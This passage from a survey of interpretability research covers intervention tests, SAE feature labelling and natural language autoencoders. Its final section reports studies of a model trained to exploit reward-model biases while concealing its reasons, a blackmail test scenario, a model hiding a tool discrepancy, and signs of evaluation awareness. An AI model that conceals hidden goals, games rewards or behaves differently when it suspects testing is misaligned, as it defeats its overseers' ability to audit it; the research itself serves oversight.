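The direction in the MLP had a large effect, even though replacing the whole MLP had almost none. Most of the direction's effect depended on activity with no connection to the output. In the same check, most of the effect of the direction in the residual stream did not depend on such activity.

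Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check would also reject the third value in the toy network, even though that value does carry the input. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this gives 1.8 instead of 5. But patching requires a vector of length 1, and this one is less than half that long. They say rescaling would strengthen their objection, but patching along the rescaled vector gives the full 5. The check still can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network, because the misleading direction reduces to the same vector and also gives 5.

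Wu and colleagues also think an effect that changes 4.2 per cent of answers is too weak to count as a finding, given that GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that moves the model's preference halfway matters even if it seldom changes the answer alone. That is reasonable, but the GPT-2 patch was still only partly successful.

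A more basic objection is that the toy network can be divided up in more than one way. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of its hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the faithful one, but reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components. They also consider whether the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel and that the patch separates. They find this implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

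Wu and colleagues would rather call these effects discoveries about the geometry of representations than illusions. Which pathway a patch uses may not matter to someone who wants to control the model, but it matters to a defender of the matching view, because a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs can't explain what the model does in them.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

If many explanations fit one network, it may be better to ask which of them differ in substance. Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. Other interpretations describe the same circuit more coarsely, so a circuit has no single interpretation until someone chooses a level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva still think we can define equivalence between two interpretations, by requiring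 that every model that implements one also implements the other.

Their test, *Congruity*, applies this idea to two models without requiring anyone to specify the algorithm either one uses. A researcher first creates a variant of model 1 that should work the same way, by altering parts of the model that lie outside its circuit for the task. She then checks whether model 1's activations are closer to the variant's or to model 2's. Activations are close if a linear function can turn one set into the other with little error. She does the same starting from model 2, and repeats both comparisons many times. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means this measure can't distinguish the two models.

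Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They hand-built six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 different networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Four of the algorithms sorted the list first, and scores between different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43. The other two counted duplicates, and scores between a sorting algorithm and a counting one averaged 0.01.

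They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on sentences about two people, because earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for them. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If Pythia's 160-million-parameter model works like the one with 2.8 billion, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one. But models in a family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differ, so the hand-built networks are better evidence that the test detects algorithms.

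In a more exploratory experiment, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with its identification of parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens and higher for closing brackets and full stops, whose placement depends heavily on grammar.

Researchers can therefore measure equivalence, but they first have to identify the circuit and choose how to compare activations. The comparison used here is linear. Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations, and vice versa, within limits that depend on how much the interpretations leave out and whether the activations preserve the relevant differences. They also note that if every alignment map is allowed, any circuit counts as an implementation, as Sutter and colleagues also showed.

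### Ways to narrow the class

The most obvious reply to that result is to allow only linear maps. This restriction is partly a choice, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify it formally. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas IIA with the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues feel this favours linear maps but can't say exactly why. One reason might be that a layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so it can read a linearly coded variable in one step. If a map needs eight layers of its own to find the variable, there is less reason to think the model can decode it. This argument is based on how models work, but it isn't decisive, since several of the model's layers could decode the variable together. Some linear maps in the study also scored higher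 than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

Researchers choose which maps to allow, but they can then run the same search on an untrained network and measure how much the explanation's score differs from its score on the trained one. If the explanation scores 100 per cent on the untrained network, its score on the trained network is no evidence about what the model learned.

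Another reply is to require that an explanation work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps for the language models worked on new sentences but failed when the names were new as well. A map that has memorised names therefore passes one test of generalisation and fails another. The researcher chooses the test, and she might reasonably choose new names because the proposed algorithm concerns only their order. Whether the explanation then passes depends on the model and the map.

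Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe several *explanatory virtues*, properties that they consider reliable signs of truth and therefore good reasons to prefer one explanation to another. One is fruitfulness, or success on new data, which they distinguish from accuracy, or success on the data the explanation was made to fit. Another is simplicity, which they describe three ways to measure: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently.

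The ranking can also depend on small details of how we measure simplicity. XOR is "a or b, but not both", and it is also "a but not b, or b but not a". Each version needs three AND or OR gates. If we count negations too, the first version is simpler, because it has one and the second has two. It would be odd to conclude from one negation that a network uses the first version. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

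The simplest explanation can be wrong. In the four-unit network, an explanation that describes only one pair of units is simpler than one that describes both pairs, and it predicts every answer, but the network uses both pairs. Simplicity is a better guide to truth if training tends to produce simple mechanisms, and researchers would have to check whether that is true of the model they are studying.

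Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be *hard to vary*, meaning that no small edit improves the balance between fit and complexity. Formally, an explanation E should be a local maximum of

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) is E's complexity. This is a good defence against explanations that survive by adding an exception for every failure. But a function can have several local maxima, so two quite different explanations might both be hard to vary.

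Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter requirement, that anyone who leaves a component out of an explanation should give causal evidence that it doesn't matter. An account of the four-unit network that mentions only one pair fails this requirement, because changing the other pair changes the answer. This restriction depends less on the interpreter's taste than the others do, although she still chooses how to disturb the omitted parts.

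If several explanations remain, a researcher can report all of them and say what they agree on. Joshi and colleagues point out that this is enough for some tasks. Classifying prompts with a linear probe doesn't require knowing which axes in activation space are the model's own, since the classes stay separable if the axes rotate. To steer a model, it may be enough to find a subspace that contains the concept. Editing one piece of knowledge requires more, because a researcher has to change it without disturbing its neighbours.

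### Magnets and perspectives

Joshi and colleagues hold that what an interpreter can identify depends on the available interactions, which they call *affordances*. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet shows the difference. Similarly, if the cheerful texts in a collection are all about sport and the gloomy ones all about politics, a researcher can't use them to tell whether a direction represents sentiment or topic. She needs texts that separate the two, such as gloomy sports reports.

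This resembles Giere's view that each instrument responds to only some aspects of a thing. But it supports relativism less than it may seem to, because the magnetised filing was already magnetised before anyone brought a magnet near it. Two researchers with different tools may be left with different classes of explanation, but they can combine their results by keeping only the explanations that pass both sets of tests. If they agree on what the explanations predict and have made no mistakes, a true explanation will be among those that remain.

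The comparison with a magnet works less well for interventions that add something of their own. A magnet held near an unmagnetised filing can temporarily magnetise it, and a careless experimenter might conclude that the filing was already magnetised. Similarly, Makelov and colleagues' patch activated a normally silent pathway, and Sutter and colleagues' maps made untrained models behave as if they had learned a task. Before researchers treat an intervention as revealing structure, they need to know what it does to a model that lacks that structure.

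## Do feature labels say what a feature does?

An intervention can show that a latent matters to an answer, but the result doesn't depend on the latent's label. Labels come from a separate procedure. A dictionary can contain millions of latents, so researchers usually have language models write and check the labels.

### From passages to labels

Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. They showed GPT-4 some passages on which a neuron was active and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each word of a passage. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so perfect predictions would score 1 and useless ones about 0.

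In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to SAEs as a three-step pipeline and made it much cheaper.

1. Run the target model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, show a language model 40 short passages that activate it, with the activating words marked, and ask for a label.
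3. Give the label to a language model along with other passages, and ask which of them activate the latent.

Labelling a million latents this way costs about $200. The pipeline's scores mostly measure whether a label predicts *when* a latent fires, not how strongly, because a typical latent is inactive on more than 99.99 per cent of text. In *detection*, a model judges whether a whole passage activates the latent. In *fuzzing*, some words in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the words that activate the latent. If a latent fires on "the" only in legal documents, but its label is just "the word 'the'", the label may do well on fuzzing but will do badly on detection, because nearly every passage contains "the".

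### Which passages, and how general a label?

The choice of passages can change the label. Paulo and colleagues found that passages with the strongest activations tend to produce short, specific labels that don't fit the weaker activations. Passages from the whole range produce labels that cover more cases but can be too broad to be informative. The "Golden Gate Bridge" latent, for example, also responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, so a sample with more weak activations might have led to the label "San Francisco landmarks". Either label could be accurate if it came with the range of activations it describes, but published labels seldom include that range.

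A label that is too broad can still get a high score. Suppose a latent fires only on passages about Texas, but its label is "places in the United States". The judge uses the label to predict which passages activate the latent, given 50 that do and 50 random ones that don't. If two of the random passages mention other American places, a judge following the label is right about 98 of the 100 passages. If the random passages are replaced with 50 about other American states, the judge is right about only 50.

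*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests labels on sentences that resemble those that activate a latent but don't activate it themselves. The paper reports that existing labels tend to be too broad and to fail to capture the several meanings some latents have. Its method builds a label from separate components and revises it repeatedly.

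Such counterexamples can also show that a label is wrong altogether. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that seemed to detect reasoning. They inserted words associated with each latent into other text to see whether the words alone would activate it, and used a language model to find further counterexamples. They found no genuine reasoning features among the latents. Their theoretical analysis suggests this may be because SAE training keeps simple cues that regularly accompany reasoning, perhaps a word like "therefore", and discards the more varied activity that goes with them. The models may still represent reasoning in a way these SAEs missed.

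### Passages that fit the label but not the latent

Detection scores are also a poor measure of how often a latent fails to activate on passages that fit its label. The "Texas" latent described earlier was strongly active on 200 of 100,000 passages, including only 190 of the 1,000 about Texas. If a detection test draws half its passages from those 200 and half from the other 99,800, the label is right for 95 per cent of the first half and about 99 per cent of the second, since few passages in the second half are about Texas. The label therefore scores about 97 per cent, even though the latent was not strongly active on 81 per cent of the passages about Texas.

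In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a latent activates on new texts similar to those that already activate it, which they call the latent's *sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar texts, and calculated the proportion that activated the latent. They left the label out of the test because, if a text written to fit the label failed to activate the latent, the problem could be either the label or the latent. In early trials, giving GPT the automatic labels along with the passages made the new texts less likely to activate the latents, apparently because some of the labels were too general.

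The main test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. People rated 79 per cent of the new texts that did not activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the original passages, compared with 83 per cent of real activating passages, so flaws in the new texts rarely explain the failures.

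Only 6 per cent of the well-labelled latents did this badly. But Tian and colleagues excluded 79 per cent of the latents they sampled, which fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened, so the sensitivity of those latents is unknown. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger. One known cause is that a general latent, such as one for mathematics, can fail to fire when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, fires. A researcher who removes the mathematics latent may then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept of mathematics while doing algebra.

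### One label for a hundred latents

A label can describe a latent correctly without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand, taken from two small models. They had used only 235 different labels, and 101 latents were labelled "plural nouns". According to notes that accompanied the labels, some of these fired mainly in algebra and others in several languages.

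McCann proposes a test that pairs a latent with a similar one. The judge sees one passage that activates only the first latent and another that activates only the second, and has to use the label to tell which is which. The label "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 if both latents respond to plural nouns, however well it scored on detection.

In this collection, 82 per cent of the latents share a label with at least one other. McCann expects automatic labels to be at least as repetitive, but the collection may not be typical. Of its 15 most common labels, 13 concern singular and plural forms, so many latents were bound to be similar. Even so, a sentence such as "the model uses the plural-noun feature" could refer to any of 101 latents.

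### Good labels for untrained models

When researchers tested alignment maps on untrained networks, they found that a good score could come from the map rather than from anything the network had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested labels in the same way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of the same models with random weights. One version had the weights from before training, and in others they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise every time the word appeared.

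For each SAE, they labelled 100 latents with Llama 3.1 70B and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, while labels for the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

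The table shows labels from four versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In each case, the latent was active on the same word in all three of the passages that activated it most strongly.

| Model | Word | Part of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | "Development" | "Nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business" |
| Before training | "papers" | "The word 'papers' is often used in contexts referring to written documents" |
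| Random, but with the trained word vectors | "tasks" | "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished" |
| Entirely random | "Stark" | "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something" |

The "Stark" label is wrong, because the word came from the place name Starkville, a lighting company and Tony Stark, a film character. But the labels for "papers" and "tasks" are roughly right. A network with random weights still turns the same word into a similar pattern of activation each time, so an SAE can learn to detect the word. The control destroys this regularity, which is probably why its labels score so badly. Since labels for a random network can be accurate, an accurate label is no evidence that training gave the model a concept.

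Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, but in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. Some latents in trained models responded to many words and still had accurate labels, as we would expect of latents for abstract concepts. An average score does not distinguish these latents from the simple ones.

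Randomness in the SAE itself makes little difference to the scores either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that labels scored 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and 0.87 for random baselines. If a label would score almost as well when the latent's direction or activity was partly random, its score can't be strong evidence that the latent is one of the model's own units.

### What activates a latent and what it changes

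All these tests concern what activates a latent, but people often read a label as a description of what the latent does. "People are leaving the building" would predict well when a smoke alarm is ringing, but it would be a bad description of what sets the alarm off, since people leave because of the alarm. "Smoke in the kitchen" also predicts the ringing, but nobody could learn from it that the alarm makes people leave.

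Suppose a latent fires on harmful requests. The model might use it to refuse or to choose a more formal tone, or might not use it at all. The label "harmful requests" would get the same detection score in each case, because a detection test changes nothing in the model. Joshi and colleagues therefore place automatic labels on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, association. McCann reports that Huang and colleagues found that a high score doesn't necessarily predict what happens when researchers intervene.

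Latent 3962, from a dictionary that Bricken and colleagues made for a one-layer language model, has labels of both kinds. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, discusses it among the latents active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". A person labeled it "Words predicting me/myself/I ?". A language model wrote a paragraph concluding that it fires on "first person pronouns, actions, and adverbs relating to the passage of time".

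Grindrod thinks the short label misses the subtlety of what the latent fires on. That seems right, but the short label is mainly about which words come next. The latent makes words such as "myself", "my" and "me" more likely, and since the model has only one layer, no later layer can change this effect. So the person's label describes the latent's likely output, while the language model's label mostly describes its input.

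The automatic label also has a fault unrelated to length. It uses the words the latent promotes as further evidence of what the latent fires on, but a latent can make "myself" more likely without firing on "myself". The strongest activations listed in the label were on "wanted", "kickstart", "my" and "period", and only "my" is a first-person pronoun.

The same latent can have one accurate label for what activates it and another for what it does. Earlier layers determine which texts activate it, while later layers and the final choice of word determine what its activity changes. Marks and colleagues' notes include "plural nouns" latents that predict "are" or "were". In "the keys to the cabinet are", a latent that fires on "keys" and helps to produce "are" would fit both labels, "plural nouns" and "promotes plural verbs".

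For some latents, only the output is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts share no simple property. A judge would have to repeat much of the model's computation to predict where the latent fires. The detection score was only 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5.

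Paulo and colleagues therefore also score labels by intervention. They have the model write text with and without a change to the latent, and measure how much the change helps a language model to guess the label:

S = average log p(label | text with the change) − average log p(label | ordinary text).

If a label such as "words about reputation" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after ordinary text and 1 in 100 after the altered text, S is the natural log of 10, or about 2.3. The strength of the change has to be the same for every latent in a comparison, because a strong enough change can make a model repeat one word over and over, which is easy to label but probably has little to do with the latent's normal role.

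### Reading a latent's role from the weights

A less compute-intensive way to describe outputs is to list the words whose scores a latent's dictionary direction raises. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, recommended adding these words to the labelling prompt because they capture the latent's causal effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) also used them to produce "output-centric" descriptions.

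Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read both inputs and outputs from the weights, without collecting any passages. Let r be the vector that the SAE uses to detect a latent, and w the latent's dictionary direction. Each word t has a vector e_t that represents it at the start of the model and a vector u_t that the model uses at the end to score it as the next word. Leaving out a normalisation step,

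- r · e_t measures how strongly the input word t tends to activate the latent, and
- w · u_t measures how much the latent directly raises the score of t as the next word.

If the ten words with the highest scores are closely related, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer", the latent has a clear word-level meaning on that side.

In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in the early layers had a clear meaning on the input side, but almost none did after the first third of the model. The proportion with a clear meaning on the output side rose from nearly zero in the early layers to more than half in the last layer. The exact percentages depend on Liu and Deng's cut-offs, but the pattern was similar with others. So neither input words nor outputs alone are enough to describe latents throughout the model.

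Liu and Deng then removed latents with a clear output meaning and measured the effect on the word each was supposed to promote. They compared each with another latent of similar size that was active at the same position but had no clear meaning. Removing the latent with a clear meaning had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This is much better evidence of a latent's role than a detection score, although it covers only the effect on a particular word.

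Other latents influence where the next layer's attention goes. When Liu and Deng removed latents that seemed to specialise in directing attention, the attention pattern changed much more than when they removed comparison latents. The median change in each test was at least 43 times as large for latents that affect what a position in the text attends to, and at least 9 times for latents that affect how much attention a position receives. Such a latent might help the model attend from a pronoun back to a name without being tied to any particular word, in which case neither list of words would reveal what it does.

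Automatic labels seldom describe a feature's effect on the model's output. Grindrod lists a random sample of 25 labels for Gemma 2 2B. Twelve begin with "references to" or "terms related to", and all 25 describe kinds of text, even the five from the last layer, where a latent can affect only the output. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports that 19 of 50 labels for the same model, checked by hand, were faulty. Seven of the faulty labels didn't mention the output, though affecting it seemed to be the latent's main role. Seven more were for latents that often failed to fire where the label implied they would. The sample is small, and someone else might have judged the labels differently.

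*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to label latents without passages. The method inserts a latent's dictionary direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can also label latents from other SAEs. The labels depend less on which passages happened to be sampled, but someone still has to check whether a label describes what activates the latent, what the latent changes, or both.

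### Are labels arbitrary if two of them fit?

A person and a language model described latent 3962 differently, and nothing in the latent's vectors marks either description as the official one. Even if researchers can choose either description, that does not necessarily mean that labels are a matter of taste or that any label would do.

One label may describe the inputs a latent fires on and another the outputs it promotes, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. The claim that a latent promotes "myself" would be false if removing the latent left the probability of "myself" unchanged wherever it fired, even if the description of its inputs were perfect. That description would be wrong if the latent fired mostly on unrelated text, such as recipes, whatever it promoted.

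When two labels answer the same question, one is often better. In Grindrod's example, a person labelled another latent, 3663, "Physical/human-body-related verbs", while the automatic label refers to physical actions "involving force or effort". Grindrod found that the strongest activations included phrases such as "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", which involve parts of the body but hardly any effort. The person's label was more accurate, and anyone with access to the passages can check this.

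Sometimes two labels for what activates a latent both pass every test so far. "Texas" and "Texan politics" would both fit if all the passages about Texas in the sample were about its politics. The researcher can then find a passage about Texan cookery and see whether the latent fires. If no text could separate two labels, as may be true of "verbs about the body" and "verbs for bodily movement" on some readings, they are equivalent as descriptions of what activates the latent, and choosing between them is a matter of taste. But this doesn't support a third label, such as "verbs about cookery", that fails on the passages already collected.

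## Do English explanations of activations describe or only identify them?

A feature label describes one latent across all the text that activates it, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's whole activation at one point in one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents it as turning Claude's thoughts into text. But the text an NLA produces can contain enough clues to tell one activation from another without describing either correctly.

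### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes four or five short fragments of text. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads these fragments. A learned map then turns its state at the last word into an estimate of the original activation.

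If h is the activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess, then training tries to reduce the average squared distance between h and the guess:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns to guess better from the texts it gets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to better guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE),

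FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Someone who ignored the text and always guessed the average would get an FVE of 0, and perfect guesses would get 1. If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gets this down to 0.15, its FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. For the layer that produces (2, 2) for passages about French wine and (2, 0) for passages about other wine, a verbaliser could write "beer" for (2, 2) and "cheese" for (2, 0). If the reconstructor learned to turn each word back into its activation, the FVE would be 1 even though both descriptions were false.

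In practice, the text stays readable because of how training starts. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text, without seeing the activations, and listed the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting the next words. The verbaliser then learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the descriptions. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from moving far from how it wrote after the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though their FVE kept rising.

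The two copies might also have developed a private code hidden in ordinary-looking English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their fragments and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the words' meaning rather than their exact form. But this doesn't show that the words are true of the activation, since "bière" and "fromage" would distinguish the two kinds of wine passage as well as "beer" and "cheese" do.

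### Evidence that the explanations are informative

The evidence that NLA explanations are often right comes mostly from other tests. In one, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them, Δ, to the model's real activation at the line break:

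h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The steering succeeded only about half the time, though, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter test replaces the model's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This didn't change what Opus 4.6 wrote, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 write "mouse". The NLA used for Haiku 3.5 was trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found the model planning rhymes.

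Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might just make a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, so the edit changed its choice without naming the new answer. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

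NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In four other conversations, where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the explanations also referred early to the eventual language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and then found such examples.

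Explanations that suggest a model suspects it is being tested are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random words or pieces of words in each of Opus 4.6's responses, and flagged a response if any explanation referred to a test or benchmark. The share of flagged responses exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the responses never mentioned being tested. According to Anthropic, the share was 26 per cent for a popular set of coding problems and below 1 per cent for ordinary conversations. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it the other way. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged.

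The researchers treat these rates as useful for comparisons, not as measurements of how strongly a model believes something. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA picked up less suspicion than the model expressed in its written reasoning, apparently because the 50 sampled positions usually missed the short passage where the suspicion appeared.

The auditing benchmark had a known answer. Researchers trained a variant of Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal its reason. An AI agent had to investigate the model and find the cause of its odd behaviour. Agents with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with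 less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools, including SAEs. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When agents could search the invented documents, the search was enough and the NLA added nothing.

Later studies have used other cases with known answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied an NLA to the difference between a model's activations before and after it learned to keep a secret word, and recovered the word for most of the models tested. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a piece of prose. With almost every wording of the question,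 the model guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had picked up from the text but could not easily report.

### Invented details

The explanation that mentioned the rabbit also quoted the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which isn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions *confabulations*. They had a second model extract the checkable claims from explanations of ordinary text and judge whether each was true. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or details, and most false claims were related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even though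 reconstruction improved.

The researchers also tested whether deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. It did on average, but the results were too noisy to verify any single claim. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading NLA explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming anything important by another method.

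This advice works well for claims about the text, which anyone can check, but less well for claims about what the model is doing. In one case, a user told Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this account. Without the graph, a reader could not have distinguished the account from a plausible invention.

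To reward true claims directly, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude judge the verbaliser's claims against the text and added its scores to the reward. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims, but apparently by making the descriptions vaguer. One description that had wrongly placed a Korean language club at a particular university became "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language". A short period of the same supervision at the end of training made the checkable claims more accurate with much less vagueness.

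### Identifying and describing

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem would remain even if an NLA never invented details. They imagine an explanation in which one half lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the other half describes the model as choosing to break bad news gently. The first half helps the reconstructor find the right region of activation space. The second half is about what the state does, and the reconstructor may not need it. Replacing it with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. They compare this to a witness whose description helps the police pick a suspect out of a line-up but doesn't establish what the suspect did that night.

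They distinguish *identifying* a state, which means giving enough information to pick it out, from *characterising* it, which means saying what it does. Reconstruction rewards only identification. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports direct evidence of this gap from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a method very similar to NLAs. His system's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly confirmed that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

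Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiment the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, as we would expect if words help the reconstructor by being near the right region, whether or not they are true. The experiment also tested only claims about the text, not claims about what a state does.

The steering results seem to count against the objection, since changing "rewarded" to "penalised" changed the model's behaviour in the direction expected from the new wording. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows the state is causally connected to the choice, but doesn't show whether it is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give certain answers. They also suggest that steering with the difference vector may work much like adding a sentence to the prompt, because the vector contains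 whatever the edit expressed.

The second point is more serious. Suppose the verbaliser invented the claim that even numbers are rewarded, and the activation didn't contain it. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation would still produce a vector that means something like "penalised, not rewarded", because the reconstructor is built from the target model and probably processes words much as the target does. Adding that vector might make the model choose odd numbers. Steering with a random vector can't rule this out. A better control would be to make the same edit in an explanation known to be false and see whether it steers the model equally well.

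Defenders of NLAs can give up the reconstruction score as evidence of truth and still keep much of the method. Some of what Šekrst and Geld would count as identification is also true description. For example, the explanation that the model takes the user for a Russian speaker identifies an activation by describing what it represents, even if it leaves out what the model does with this information. The independent evidence for this explanation was good, since it led the researchers to look for the faulty training data. The method also makes claims about a state's role easier to test. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose editing such a claim, checking whether the reconstruction changes and, if it does, steering the model with the difference. With the control for invented claims, this would be an intervention test like the one Lindsey and colleagues ran when they swapped Texas for California.

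Their objection is hardest to answer where people most want to use NLAs. Experiments with steering and more realistic prompts show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond in the same way. "The model believes it is being tested" is a stronger claim than either of these, and no experiment has yet distinguished it from them.

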